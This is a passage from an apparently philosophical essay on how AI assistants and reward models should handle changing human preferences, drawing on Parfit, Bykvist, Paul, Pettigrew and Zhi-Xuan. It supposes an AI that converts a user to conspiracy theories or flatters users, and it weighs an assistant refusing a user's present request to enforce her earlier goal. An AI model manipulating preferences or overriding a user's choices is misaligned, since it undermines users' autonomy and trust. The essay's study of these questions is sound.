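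Parfit also has an example close to Alice's request. A young Russian nobleman plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he makes his wife promise to hold him to the plan even if he later begs her not to. Parfit suggests she could reasonably think the older man can't release her from a promise to the younger one. One reply is that the younger man knew less than the older one. He didn't know what he would learn or who would depend on him by the time he inherited, and Alice may have known just as little about living on a strict diet.

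Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and will prefer being married if they stay single. His answer is that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. What counts is how you feel about a life while you are living it. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, illustrates this with a person who has two possible lives:

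| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While living life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While living life 2 | 8 | 6 |

Positive numbers mean that she likes the life, and negative numbers mean that she dislikes it. She prefers life 1 whichever life she leads, but she would be indifferent to life 1 while living it (0) and would like life 2 while living it (6). Bykvist compares these two numbers and concludes that life 2 is better for her.

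If Bykvist is right, pairwise comparisons can be misleading. They would record only that life 1 won both times, and a reward model trained on them would score life 1 higher. To apply his rule, a developer would have to ask people to rate how good their own situation is, and assume that a given rating means the same thing in either life.

Bykvist's rule seems to favour converting Bob, who would rate his life with conspiracy theories at 100 and his original life at 10. Bykvist avoids this result by assuming from the start that all the attitudes are rational, autonomous and authentic. We can therefore use the rule to compare acceptable preferences, but not to decide which ones are acceptable. The rule also assumes that people's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, so it fits a choice between two chatbots better than it fits Alice's change of mind.

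Bykvist explains why Alice's change of mind is so hard to handle. Some desires are conditional on lasting. For example, a person may want to be married only if they will still want it once they are. Ideals don't have this condition. One of his examples is wanting to be healthy in the future even if you have become lazy by then. If Alice's goal was an ideal, her craving for fast food doesn't cancel it. If she wanted to eat well only for as long as she cared about it, the goal ended when she stopped caring.

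Paul (*Transformative Experience*, 2014) is more sceptical that people can make such choices rationally. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change what people value, and nobody can know what these experiences are like before having them. Paul therefore argues that people can't make these decisions in the usual way, by comparing how much they would value each outcome. One reply is that people can treat their future values as uncertain and learn about them from others who have made the same choice. A panel could supply such evidence, for instance by showing how people felt after a year with an AI companion. Paul answers that someone who decides from statistics about other people isn't choosing from their own point of view.

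Pettigrew, who had spent over a decade deciding whether to adopt a child, thinks that rational choice is still possible. He proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future values and acting on the weighted average. Suppose that when Alice set her goal, she rated refusing fast food 6 points above ordering it, and that she now rates ordering it 4 points above refusing. With a weight w on her earlier values, the assistant should refuse if

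6w − 4(1 − w) > 0,

which means that w must be above 0.4. The formula shows exactly what Alice and her critics disagree about, but nothing in her ratings says what w should be. Carroll and colleagues add that reconsidering the weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans. The assistant might fill the fridge with vegetables on Monday and order pizza every night from Tuesday.

Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician but has completely lost interest and now wants to study physics. Few people would tell her to join a band just because she once wanted to. But he argues that people who benefit from someone else's sacrifice owe some weight to that person's preferences, and he extends this to past selves. If Alice kept to a hard diet for a year and now enjoys the health it brought her, her earlier self has a stronger claim than if she had announced the goal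 last week. *Prudence and past selves* (2017) likewise argues that people can still benefit their past selves.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to similar principles by arguing that you can't throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that we can have obligations we never agreed to, even ones that nobody may force us to meet. That reply supports only part of the case for stability, because even if Alice has an obligation to her earlier self, it doesn't follow that her assistant may enforce it.

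### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for developers. A preference only ranks one option above another, while people's reasons for the ranking come from values such as honesty, health or humour. If a user who values health picks a salad on Monday and a sandwich on Tuesday, that value may not have changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It would be uncertain about what people want, put their values ahead of some immediate requests, and let those values grow or even drift without manipulating them.

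They argue that RLHF already works partly this way. Raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would want it themselves. If so, a rater's growing dislike of long replies is a reason to change the reward model only if it reflects a better judgement of what helps users.

This would settle some cases, such as Bob's, because a good assistant wouldn't convert him, whatever he said afterwards. It would help less with Alice's, because a good assistant respects both her values and her autonomy, and here they conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide what the standards are, and they suggest training assistants on people's judgements of ideal behaviour. Those judgements can change too. If people who have used flattering chatbots for years come to think that a good assistant flatters, a developer will face the same choice about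 whether to follow them.

### What a panel can settle

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she scores the trainer doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge makes her energetic, and then she scores doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100.

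Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. But a panel that recorded every score and every change would contain identical data for both, so no formula that uses only those data can give different answers. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the cases, for example by including the reasons behind the scores, but somebody would still have to decide which reasons matter.

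Researchers can use a panel to answer many of the factual questions about a preference change, such as whether it lasts, whether it came from new information, whether people approve of it and, with random assignment, how much of it the AI caused. The answers often make it easy to decide which preferences a reward model should follow. Hardly anyone thinks it should preserve a factual mistake or follow ratings that changed because a rater was exhausted at the end of a shift.

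The remaining question is mostly a judgement about how much influence on people's preferences is acceptable and how much weight their earlier preferences should have. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* argues that even when an AI's prediction is correct, a decision can lack legitimacy if the people it affects have no recognised way to challenge it. A developer who holds users to their earlier preferences should therefore at least let them see and change what the system has stored.

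For Alice, this could be a waiting period that she chooses when she sets her goal. The assistant would drop the goal if, a day later, she still wanted it to. A craving would usually pass in that time, while a considered change of mind would not. Panel data could help set the length of the wait. If most such reversals disappear by the next morning and few of the remaining ones disappear in the following week, one day is enough. The assistant should ask Alice before she is hungry whether she wants to be held to her goal at all.
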